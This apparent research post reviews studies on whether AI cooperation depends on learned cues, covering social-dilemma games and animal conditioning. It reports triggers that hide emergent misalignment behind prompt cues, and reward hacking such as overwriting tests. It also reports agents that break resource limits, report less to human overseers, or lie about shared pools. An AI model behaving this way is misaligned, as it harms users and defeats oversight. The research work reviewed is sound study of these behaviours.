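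With enough training on a perfectly reliable cue, the cue's meaning may hardly matter. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97 to 100% of questions about everyday knowledge. The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason after the word "chicken", because the word had replaced "okay" in its training data. When its answers opened with "chicken", it scored 37.2% on a maths test, compared with 2.4% for a model trained without the replacement and given the same opening.

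When Jia and Wu removed the note, the models still answered 72 to 78% of the everyday questions correctly. But on maths questions, removing a similar cue left accuracy at 32 to 41%, compared with 81 to 87% for models trained with a cue that was right only half the time. Jia and Wu do not say what caused the difference between the everyday and maths results, because the two experiments also differed in format and training settings. How well behaviour survives the loss of a cue evidently varies a great deal between tasks, even when the cue was equally reliable in training.

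How reliable a cue must be is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues varied how often the instruction about answer tags appeared on factual questions rather than maths problems. On the harder maths problems, its effect was 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but zero at 70% and at most about 2 points at lower levels. The two-weight model predicts a gradual decline instead of a threshold, since the early push on the cue weight at 70% should still be two thirds of the push at 80%. Yang and colleagues did only one run at each level, so the apparent threshold might be partly chance. Jia and Wu also found a steep rise with reliability, but on maths questions it was centred between about 86% and 94%.

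In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, but here even exceptions in a fifth of cases removed only half the effect. This may be because an agent that ran past the coin lost its reward, while a needless search usually carried no penalty, so the exceptions did little to correct it. Lending may be similar, since an assistant with time to spare loses little by either lending or refusing. A few exceptions might therefore not change its behavior much.

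Yang and colleagues removed the effect by penalising unnecessary searches. A second language model judged whether each tool use was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary use reduced the reward by 0.5. The trained model then searched on at most 0.3% of maths problems, with or without the tag, and answered about as accurately as a model trained without tags. This worked even though training never included a maths problem with a search-related tag. However, they report results for this remedy only on maths problems, where never searching is the right policy, so it is unclear whether the model still searched when it needed to.

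### Harmful answers behind a cue

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow subject can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues show that mixing in harmless examples, which appears to prevent this, can instead confine the harmful answers to prompts that resemble the harmful part of the training data.

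In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other recipes were safe. They then asked eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. It gave none to the ordinary versions of these questions. Misalignment depended less strictly on the cue in GPT-4.1, which also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

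Mentioning the sea led the models to give harmful answers even though the questions had nothing to do with cooking, so they had learned a tendency to do harm that went beyond poisoning fish dishes. Likewise, a sign of dependence might come to control how helpful a learner is in general, as well as whether it lends.

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful conversations with examples in which the model supplied code containing security flaws without any warning. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text, which resembled the coding examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the cue and less than 0.4% of the time without it. With 90% insecure code, the rate was 25.0% with the cue and still below 0.4% without it. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the cue were 31.2% and 43.3%, respectively,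 and the rate without it never exceeded 2.1%.

Results varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On some questions, misaligned answers became less frequent as the share of insecure code rose, and this pattern held across repeated training runs, so it was not just noise. A weaker training signal therefore may not always produce a weaker condition.

### What later benign training left behind

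Training on good examples afterwards may not fully remove a bad tendency. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. This nearly eliminated misaligned answers on standard tests. With the coding cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned at the end, compared with none from a model never trained on the insecure code. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

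The later training therefore worked in absolute terms, but it seems to have barely changed the cue's relative influence. They explain this by distinguishing a model's general tendencies from those tied to a context. The helpful conversations contained no code templates, so they directly corrected only the general tendencies.

In the two-weight model, these conversations also change only the general weight, and change it less as the answers become reliably harmless. We can roughly estimate the cue's contribution to v, the model's inclination towards a misaligned answer, by converting the rates to log-odds and subtracting.

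| How GPT-4o was trained | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue | Cue's estimated contribution to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign conversations | 0.04 to 0.1% | 0.41% | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| 20% insecure code mixed with benign conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | More than 4.2 |

The first row comes from an earlier study that Dubiński and colleagues cite, and its coding prompts may have differed from theirs. All the rates are averages over several questions, so the last column is only approximate. Still, the cue contributes about as much after the benign conversations as before, as we would expect if those conversations had changed only the general weight.

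Mixing the two kinds of data at least doubled the cue's contribution. The two-weight model predicts this because the two kinds of example push the general weight in opposite directions. If an assistant learned to lend to suppliers first and to refuse non-suppliers later, its general willingness to lend would grow more at first, but the later training would then suppress it.

### Data from the model itself, and reasoning

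In a third remedy, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples. The instruction requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer suggests a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a cue.

Such cues can be hard to predict. One set of training examples gave a model the persona of Hitler with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterwards, the model almost always called itself Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did so without an instruction. It also did so a substantial share of the time when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. A sentence that denies a condition can therefore still contain enough of the cue to trigger the behaviour. Similarly, an assistant told that it no longer depends on suppliers might keep lending because the sentence mentions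 suppliers.

Most of these experiments trained models on answers written by a different model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own outputs (on-policy data). Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning models to give false answers to trivia questions, using either the models' own answers or another model's. They then repeated the training instruction with unrelated questions and measured misaligned answers.

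For GPT-4.1, on-policy data reduced the rate from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, in a similar experiment with a longer instruction, the rate fell from 18.4% to 2.1%, but for Qwen3-32B it barely changed, from 16.1% to 15.1%. In two other experiments, where users requested insecure code or bad security advice for teaching, on-policy data eliminated the effect in GPT-4.1.

A finer comparison suggests that misalignment depends on how unusual the training answers are for the model. Dubiński and colleagues sorted false answers into five sets by how improbable the model found them before fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate with the instruction rose from 0.2% after training on the most probable set to 8.7% after training on the fourth, then fell to 7.4% for the fifth. Qwen3-32B showed a similar rise, so on-policy data may help it too if the answers are typical enough.

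Including the reasoning behind each false answer in the training data also helped. With the instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on this data and 6.3% after training on the same data without the reasoning. The benefit for Qwen3-32B was weak at best. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gives a harmless explanation for the false answer, for example that the user wants an incorrect one.

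Yang and colleagues' tags triggered the action that had earned reward, even though the model was trained with on-policy reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting. The findings above might suggest that reinforcement learning is less likely than supervised fine-tuning to make behaviour depend on cues, but they concern a different effect. In that study, on-policy data reduced the unrelated harmful answers that spread from the trained behaviour. Lending is the rewarded action in the assistant's case, so the searches are the closer comparison.

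Cues can also control the side effects of reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained models in real coding environments, where the models learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. Later safety training on conversations removed the misalignment on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on tests that required the model to act as an agent.

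### Cheating that stayed close to its training tasks

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, without telling them about the flaws. Both learned to cheat in many ways, such as overwriting the tests or reading the expected answers from a file. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating.

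The habit carried over to some new tasks, including a chess environment where the model could cheat against a strong opponent. On others, the models tried one exploit and gave up, or never looked for one. In a maze task, the model could have found and read the file that determined its reward. It rarely looked, but it exploited the file the few times it found it. Tests for broader misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, found essentially no increase. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had probably learned a toolkit of strategies and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive to seek reward.

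If cooperation is learned in the same way, an assistant might learn helpful routines for familiar requests without becoming generous in general. In the new office, it would keep lending time where the work looked familiar and overlook other chances to help. In the maze, the model exploited the reward when it found the file, so much of its apparent restraint came from failing to explore. A fall in lending could also mean that the assistant hadn't noticed that anyone needed time. A tester could attribute the fall to lost dependence only if the opportunity to lend remained equally obvious.

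The broader misalignment may also have been present but hidden. A reader of the post asked whether prompts like those used in training would bring it out, as they did for Dubiński and colleagues. The tests that Yudelson and Ivanov describe do not rule this out, although some involved agentic tasks. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* points out more generally that when a behaviour does not appear under new prompts, training may have failed to produce it or may have tied it to the original ones.

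The result also depends on the training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, rewarded a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, for passing faulty tests on 103 coding problems, and its instructions included hints about how to cheat. Broad misalignment rose as soon as the model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Adding an instruction that described the cheating as acceptable prevented the rise. Yudelson and Ivanov gave no hints and required a wider range of exploits, but they are unsure which difference matters. Their models were capable of broad misalignment, since supervised fine-tuning produced it in both.

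Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed that view consistently, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on them. What a model says about a behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how the behaviour will generalise, so an assistant's assurance that it would lend to anyone is little reason to believe that it would.

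### From tags to dependence

In both planted-cue studies, the cue varied during training. In one, the model had no reason to search when maths problems were untagged. In the other, it learned from benign conversations to answer harmlessly. This is like the training situation described at the outset in which cooperation is rewarded only under dependence. Such training is more likely to make the model's behaviour conditional on the cue than training in which every partner matters and the assistant never learns what to do when a partner doesn't.

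The closest counterpart to a constant cue is fine-tuning on insecure code alone, where every example involved code. The behaviour then appeared in 20% of answers to ordinary questions, compared with 65% of answers to questions with a coding cue, a difference of about 2 in log-odds. If signs of dependence added the same amount to the log-odds of lending, an assistant that granted 98% of supplier requests would still grant about 87% of the rest. The effect on lending could differ, and a more salient cue would have a larger effect.

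The behaviours also differ from cooperation in what the models did before training. The models already tended to answer harmlessly, so they defaulted to harmless answers when the cue was missing. An assistant that lost its cue for lending would default to equally good behaviour only if it had treated independent partners generously before training.

Another difference is that Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout, which forces a model towards answers it might never produce itself. However, the searches and the image ratings show that reinforcement learning can also tie a behaviour to a cue. Such links can also arise without researchers planting them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found unintended habits in released models from several leading developers, such as rejecting true facts when a question came in a particular format. They attribute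 many of these habits to incidental patterns in separate batches of training data.

Tags and templates are much simpler than a relationship in which one party needs another. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to such a relationship by studying limits on what an agent may do. A small language model could complete more work by using more of a resource than its instructions allowed. When only a quarter of its training tasks rewarded such violations, it learned to profit from them in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task. Models trained with a penalty for breaking the limits learned to respect them, adapted when new instructions granted wider permission, and remained cautious in unfamiliar workflows. On 32 tasks in such workflows, they finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for models trained without the penalty.

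These models had learned to respond to what they were permitted to do, which is a relation between their instructions and their actions rather than a surface feature of the prompt. A model that can track permission can plausibly track dependence too. That makes it easier for reward to tie cooperation to dependence, but it also gives designers who reward cooperation with every kind of partner a better chance of teaching the rule they intended.

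## Cooperation in social dilemmas, in trained agents and released models

Needless web searches and harmful answers can show how a cue comes to control a behaviour, but neither is a form of cooperation. Researchers usually study cooperation with social dilemmas. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The points below come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso's study of released models.

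| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 points each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But if both defect, they get only 1 point each, less than the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

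Repeating the game gives the partner a chance to retaliate. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the player's previous move. Always cooperating earns the player 30 points, and always defecting earns 14. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. The partner has no eleventh round in which to retaliate, so the tenth is a small-scale example of a player no longer depending on its partner.

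Some researchers train agents to cooperate and then change the setting. Because they know what was rewarded in training, they can find out which cues the agents' cooperation depends on. Other researchers have released models play a game and record the choices they make. These models are much more capable, but their training histories are mostly secret.

### Rewarding agents for their reputation

Learners may not discover cooperation even when they depend on others. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes a population of reinforcement learners that could normally choose their partners and punish one another. Without either mechanism, the agents all ended up defecting, even though they still had information about past interactions and reputations. We therefore need to check the argument's first premise, that training rewarded cooperation,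 even where partners can respond to what a learner does.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, made cooperation pay by adding a concern for reputation to the reward. Their agents played Clean Up, a video game for five players who earn a point for every apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and a player who leaves the orchard to clean the river gives up apples for everyone's benefit. The added reward was

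−α · max(group average − own cleaning, 0) − β · max(own cleaning − group average, 0).

The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints of those ranges, an agent seen to clean 10 units less than the group average lost 27 points, about fifteen times the 1.8 points lost by one seen to clean 10 units more.

The experiment varied one cue, whether players could tell who had done the cleaning. Groups whose members could identify one another cleaned significantly more and collected more apples than anonymous groups. They also tended to take turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

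McKee and colleagues, however, trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition and tested each population only in the condition it was trained in. The anonymous agents never had much incentive to clean, so their behaviour shows what agents learn under a weaker incentive, not whether cooperation learned under a stronger one persists when the incentive weakens. To test that, someone would have to take agents trained among identifiable partners, freeze their weights, and see whether they keep cleaning in anonymous groups.

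### Moral rewards and unfamiliar games

Some experiments with language models have included a change of setting. *MoralReason* (2025) discusses a project that rewarded models for moral choices in games, with one reward based on utilitarian ethics and another on deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules. The project fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in some runs against a tit-for-tat partner. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points. The deontological reward penalised only defection against a partner who had just cooperated.

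The models then played four other two-player games, with new names for the actions, against a partner that moved at random. The relevant cue is the partner's last move. In training, a model that cooperated steadily with a tit-for-tat partner would have seen few defections. After a defection, the utilitarian reward was still higher for cooperating, while the deontological reward was the same whatever the model did next. In the new games, the utilitarian model cooperated almost every time. The deontological model almost always cooperated after the partner cooperated, but mostly defected after the partner defected.

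So when the reward did not cover partners who defected, the model mostly did not cooperate with them. This is the closest a social-dilemma experiment has come to the constant-cue case, and it offers some support for a learned condition. But retaliation against defectors is familiar from human writing, so the model may have been inclined to retaliate before it received any reward. A partner's defection is also a reason not to cooperate with it, unlike a mere lack of power.

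The models' cooperation also depended partly on features unrelated to their partners. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, the models tended to stick to the name they had learned. As a result, a model trained to be selfish looked moral, and models trained to be moral looked worse. The models behaved similarly with new names when both the rows and the columns of the points table were reversed. The utilitarian model cooperated even in a game where both players would have done better by defecting, which suggests it was not calculating the collective payoff. When prompts described a dilemma without listing any points, the models chose more randomly but still leaned towards the behavior they were trained on.

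*MoralReason* objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had generalised. *Pedagogical Games* partly answers this objection by reporting that fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. The effect appeared only when the training games were repeated public goods games of a complexity that suited the model. In these games, several players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits them all. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect.

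One possible reason is that a partner in a pair can respond directly to each defection, so cooperation can easily become a response to that partner's behaviour. In a larger group, a contribution benefits people who may have contributed nothing. If this is right, designers who want cooperation to last after agents stop depending on their partners should be wary of training it through one-to-one exchange. This explanation is speculative, though, because the two kinds of game differ in many other ways.

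### Teaching cooperation by example

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) taught cooperation through supervised fine-tuning, without reward. It used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, each team's members make recommendations in turn and then vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points count triple in round 5, fivefold in round 8 and tenfold in round 10, so the temptation to defect is greatest in the last round.

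A larger model, Kimi-K2, generated the training examples by playing 10,000 games against nine strategies. Hsing and colleagues kept examples in which it cooperated regardless of what the opponent had done and justified this by the good of everyone. They discarded examples in which it reasoned about retaliation. The opponent's behaviour varied across the remaining examples, but the response was always to cooperate. This resembles the training history in which the cue varies and cooperation always earns reward, except that the smaller model learned by imitation.

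They then changed the story around the game. The training stories included a pandemic and a climate agreement, and the new ones included a trade war and competition for computing hardware. On the new stories, teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, and teams of trained models in 95.6%. A team fine-tuned on general reasoning problems cooperated in only 31%, so the increase to 95.6% depended on the content of the training examples.

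One trained agent among four unmodified ones raised cooperation to 62.2%, mostly by persuasion. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation fell to 38%. A single agent trained by the same method to argue for defection reduced cooperation among Llama models from 62% to 13%.

The biggest change of setting was to Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents gather sugar and spice and die if they run out of either. Hsing and colleagues instructed every agent to exploit others. Trained agents still completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents, and 85% of trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of unmodified agents. The trained agents' tendency to cooperate thus persisted under new rules, private negotiation and instructions to exploit.

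In Sugarscape, however, the agents still needed one another. Half used up sugar quickly and half used up spice quickly, so they had to trade with the other type to survive. Giving an agent a lasting surplus of both would have directly tested whether it kept cooperating once it no longer depended on others. The trained agents also traded with other trained agents, so their success cannot be attributed to generosity towards partners who would have cheated them.

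In a further experiment, Hsing and colleagues let mixed teams settle into cooperation and then replaced the trained members with unmodified ones. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three trained agents, and from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one. The decline was small for stories with an obvious shared purpose, such as the pandemic, and steeper for an abstract version of the game. No agent was learning through gradient updates at this stage, but the agents could still see how the previous round had turned out. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment therefore does not show whether the agents had adopted a norm or were following the record of past cooperation.

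### Training with a shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which the partner's power to punish varied. They trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation across 147 environments. One copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight other copies as specialists and dismiss them at any time. All the copies received the same reward for the outcome, regardless of what each had contributed.

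The model also played public goods games at several points during training. When players could not punish one another, contributions fell from 81% to 31% over the course of training. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. The threat of punishment therefore raised contributions by about 15 percentage points at the start of training and about 65 by the end.

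We would expect this if reward had gradually tied the model's cooperation to its partners' ability to penalise it. However, Zarov and colleagues did not train the model on a dilemma in which punishment was only sometimes possible. All the agents in an organisation shared a reward, so none could profit at another's expense. A public goods game instead gives each player its own payoff, and the model may have become better at pursuing whatever payoff a task assigned to it. Free riding earns a player more only when nobody can punish it, so a model that had simply learned to calculate more carefully would show the same growing gap.

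Another possibility is that the model's cooperation had come to depend on its partners working for the same reward, as they always did in training. A public goods game without punishment, in which the players' points were pooled at the end, could separate these explanations. A model that responded only to payoffs would contribute, as would one that cooperated only with teammates, but a model that needed the threat of punishment as a cue would not.

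Training also made the agents less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack. Their refusals to do harm hardly changed, and at least 99% of the agents still declined to sign a falsified safety report. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although they did not test this. Cooperative behaviour can apparently decline this way without depending on any cue, so a decline over time is weak evidence that agents learned to condition cooperation on one. Comparing the game with and without punishment is more informative because both versions are observed at the same stage of training.

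None of these training experiments varied the learner's own power or its need for others. No published study appears to have rewarded an agent for cooperating while it needed its partners, then made it self-sufficient and measured whether it still cooperated. The experiment would not be difficult in a simple environment such as Sugarscape, which would need only a few agents that produced enough of everything they consumed.

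### Giving released models more power

Tests of released models have varied agents' power directly. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, groups of four agents running on the same model drew money from a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. In the basic game, each agent could take at most $30 per round. A "boss" had the same limit but moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also moved last and could take everything that was left.

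Groups did worse the more power one agent had. Across 11 models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-5 kept the pool going in all five games among equals and all five with a boss, but in none with a king.

Taking everything is usually a bad plan even for a selfish king, which is a reason to doubt that the models cooperated only while they had to. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. If the three others take $9 each, $93 remains. A king who takes it all earns 31 points and ends the game. One who takes $33 leaves $60, which doubles to $120, and so earns 26 points in every round. If the king continued like this and emptied the pool only in the last round, it would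 earn 317 points, about ten times as many as by taking everything at once.

The models seemed able to work this out. Six answered 50 questions about whether to take the maximum at once or extract sustainably for a higher total, and chose correctly 92 to 96% of the time. Yet some of the same models emptied the pool almost immediately when they played as king, which does not look like shrewd calculation. By contrast, in the games that GPT-4o and o3 sustained to the end, the king took little at first and a large share in the final round, which is close to the selfish optimum.

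Power therefore seems to have reduced cooperation in at least two ways, and neither can be traced to a reward history. Each agent's power was stated in the prompt, and its behaviour might reflect its reasoning at the time, its pretraining on text about such situations, or its later training. The models' written explanations do not show which of these was responsible. GPT-4o's reasoning was considerate of others about as often when it was king (90% of samples) as when it was a peasant (87%), but when the king could lie, the figures were 50% and 88%.

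*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites SanctSim, a public goods simulation in which agents could join an institution that punished free riders. Reasoning models tended to avoid the institution and contributed less than other models. If this holds generally, reasoning models might avoid punishment when they can, and a test that makes every agent subject to punishment would not reveal this.

### The last of ten rounds

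Affonso's study is the broadest survey of released models. It had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games in 51,906 trials. In the repeated cooperation games, the prompt usually stated that there would be ten rounds and listed everything that had happened so far. The actions had neutral names such as J and F, which changed from trial to trial, so the models could not choose an option just because it was called "cooperate".

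Three models show how widely the results varied.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 to 100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 but never in the last round, when no partner could retaliate. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero in the last round. GPT-5 Nano had almost never cooperated in earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually cooperative in the last round compared with people, who typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in that round.

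Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake. Its cooperation fell from almost 100% to 57% in round 10, but the figures in the table show that this could be due entirely to its partners' behaviour and not to the approaching end. It played against fixed strategies, some of which defect regularly. If 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9, and it responded to them as it did in the game as a whole, it would have cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives 47%, so its fall to zero seems to be a response to the last round.

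These rates may not predict how later models behave. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 56.8% for version 3. Rates also varied within a generation, with GPT-5.4 cooperating 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano. The estimates for the larger models are also imprecise, because they played each strategy only once in each game.

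### Why the last round cannot identify a learned cue

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated while its partners could penalise it and stopped when they no longer could, as the argument about dependence predicts. But at least three different processes could have produced this behaviour.

The model might have worked out the answer from the prompt, which gave the points and the number of rounds. That is enough information to see that defecting in round 10 has no later consequences. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly notes that defecting can be optimal in a repeated game when the number of rounds is known. A model that reasons this way is cooperating strategically, whether or not reward ever tied its cooperation to any cue.

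Gemini 3 Pro might instead have learned from text that players defect in the last round. Textbooks explain the reasoning, called backward induction: nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both players will defect then, which leaves no reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to round 1. Followed fully, this reasoning leads to defection in every round. Gemini 3 Pro followed it only for the last round, and many accounts of real players describe the same behavior.

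Only the third route involves the mechanism at issue, in which training rewarded the model for cooperating in interactions that would continue, and signs of continuation came to help trigger its cooperation. Nobody outside Google can check whether the model's training contained such interactions. Affonso links the steadier cooperation of Anthropic's larger models to the company's training method, but acknowledges that such observations cannot establish the cause and that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

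The models' written reasoning fits the first route best. Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. But a model that had learned to defect at the end for any reason could produce the same words. Similarly, models trained to approve of reward hacking could voice that view without acting on it.

Changing the game could narrow down why a model defects in the last round. In round 10 of 10, the announcement that the game is ending always coincides with the loss of the partner's power to retaliate. If the partner could impose a fine after the final round, a model that calculates the consequences of defecting would keep cooperating, while one that reacts to the words "round 10 of 10" would still defect. This test would show only what the model responds to. Finding out whether it learned that response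 from reward or from reading would require control over its training.

### What simple games can predict

Critics doubt that a model's score in a game like this reveals much about its behavior elsewhere. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) argues against describing a model by a single cooperation rate from one payoff table, since deployed agents will face the same dilemma with very different stakes. The language of the prompt can also matter, sometimes nearly as much as the choice of model. A finding that cooperation disappears in the last round might therefore hold for 5 points but not for 500, or in English but not in another language.

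The choice of game also matters. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and notes that its findings may not apply to other social dilemmas or more complex interactions. In Affonso's data, for example, models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand a smaller share when they bargained over a sum. If willingness to cooperate in one abstract game does not predict restraint in another, there is little reason to expect it to predict whether a model will share computing time in an office.

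These games also leave out most of what makes cooperation a moral matter. Someone who chooses J over F for points has not obviously wronged anyone, and a model may treat the task as a puzzle with a correct answer. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) therefore sets the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in realistic situations where ethical norms conflict with the player's own gain. Affonso also planned versions with cover stories but did not run them on a large scale. The story can make a difference, since cooperation in the Red-Black Game lasted longest where the story gave a reason for it.

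Some evidence, however, suggests that training on games can shape a model's conduct outside them. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on numbers alone reduced harmful actions, and Jiao and colleagues found that rewarding selfish play in one game made a model more selfish in others. This is a reason to take games seriously as training material, but a model's score in a game could still be a poor guide to how it already behaves.

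The assistant would also have less information than a player in these games, where the prompt states the payoff of each choice and often when the interaction will end. In the new office, a program only requests computing time, so even a model that defects in round 10 might keep lending because it has not detected that it no longer needs anything in return.

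## Conditioned responses and cooperative habits in animals and people

Experiments on animals and people come closer than those on artificial agents to testing whether learners keep cooperating when they no longer need to. Psychologists have long rewarded animals for responding to a signal and then changed the signal, the reward or the surroundings. Economists have paid people to cooperate and then had them play games in which cooperation was no longer profitable.

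### How cues compete

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, published in 1972, describes how an animal comes to expect an outcome such as food. Each cue has a strength V, and the animal's expectation is the total strength of all the cues present. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

αβ(λ − total V).

Here α is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which is zero if no food arrives. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. As in the two-weight model's gradient updates, changes shrink as learning proceeds, and more salient cues gain more strength.

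Suppose a bright light (α = 0.4) and a faint tone (α = 0.1) always come on together before food, with β = 1 and λ = 100. On the first trial the error is 100, so the light gains 40 and the tone 10. On the second trial the error is 50, so they gain 20 and 5.

| Trials completed | Light, trained with the tone | Tone, trained with the light | Tone, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
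| 2 | 60 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 | 77.5 | 19.4 | 41 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 87.8 |

If the tone were trained alone, its strength would eventually reach 100. When it is trained with the light, it stops at 20, because the two cues together then predict the food fully and leave no error to learn from. Psychologists call this overshadowing. An animal trained this way would respond only weakly to the tone alone, although food followed the tone every time. If a sender's power over the assistant resembles the light, and the sender's need for computing time resembles the tone, an assistant rewarded for lending would learn to lend mostly in response to power.

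### Habits and goals

A discriminative stimulus is a signal that marks when a response will earn a reward. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes experiments in which rats earned food pellets for pressing a lever, but only while a tone sounded. They pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most about 10 times outside it. The rats had learned exactly what training rewarded, like an assistant that earned reward for lending only to suppliers.

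It is harder to tell why a rat presses a lever. Bouton's laboratory made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with an injection that causes sickness, then tested the rats without giving them any pellets. If a rat now presses less, its behaviour was goal-directed: it was pressing to get the pellet. If it presses as much as before, even though it would refuse the pellet, it is pressing out of habit. Keeping the cue while removing the benefit would also distinguish cue-conditioned cooperation from strategic cooperation.

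Practice alone did not produce a habit. Rats trained with 30-second tones, only half of which brought a pellet, were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats that can press throughout a long session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When every tone brought at least one pellet, rats did form a habit, even though they earned the same total number of rewards as rats rewarded on half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. However, when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was predictable.

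If the assistant learned as these rats did, reliable rewards from suppliers would tend to make its lending habitual, and it would keep lending after their data had lost its value. But a single session with sugar pellets instead of the usual grain made the rats' pressing goal-directed again, as did an unexpected meal just before the test.

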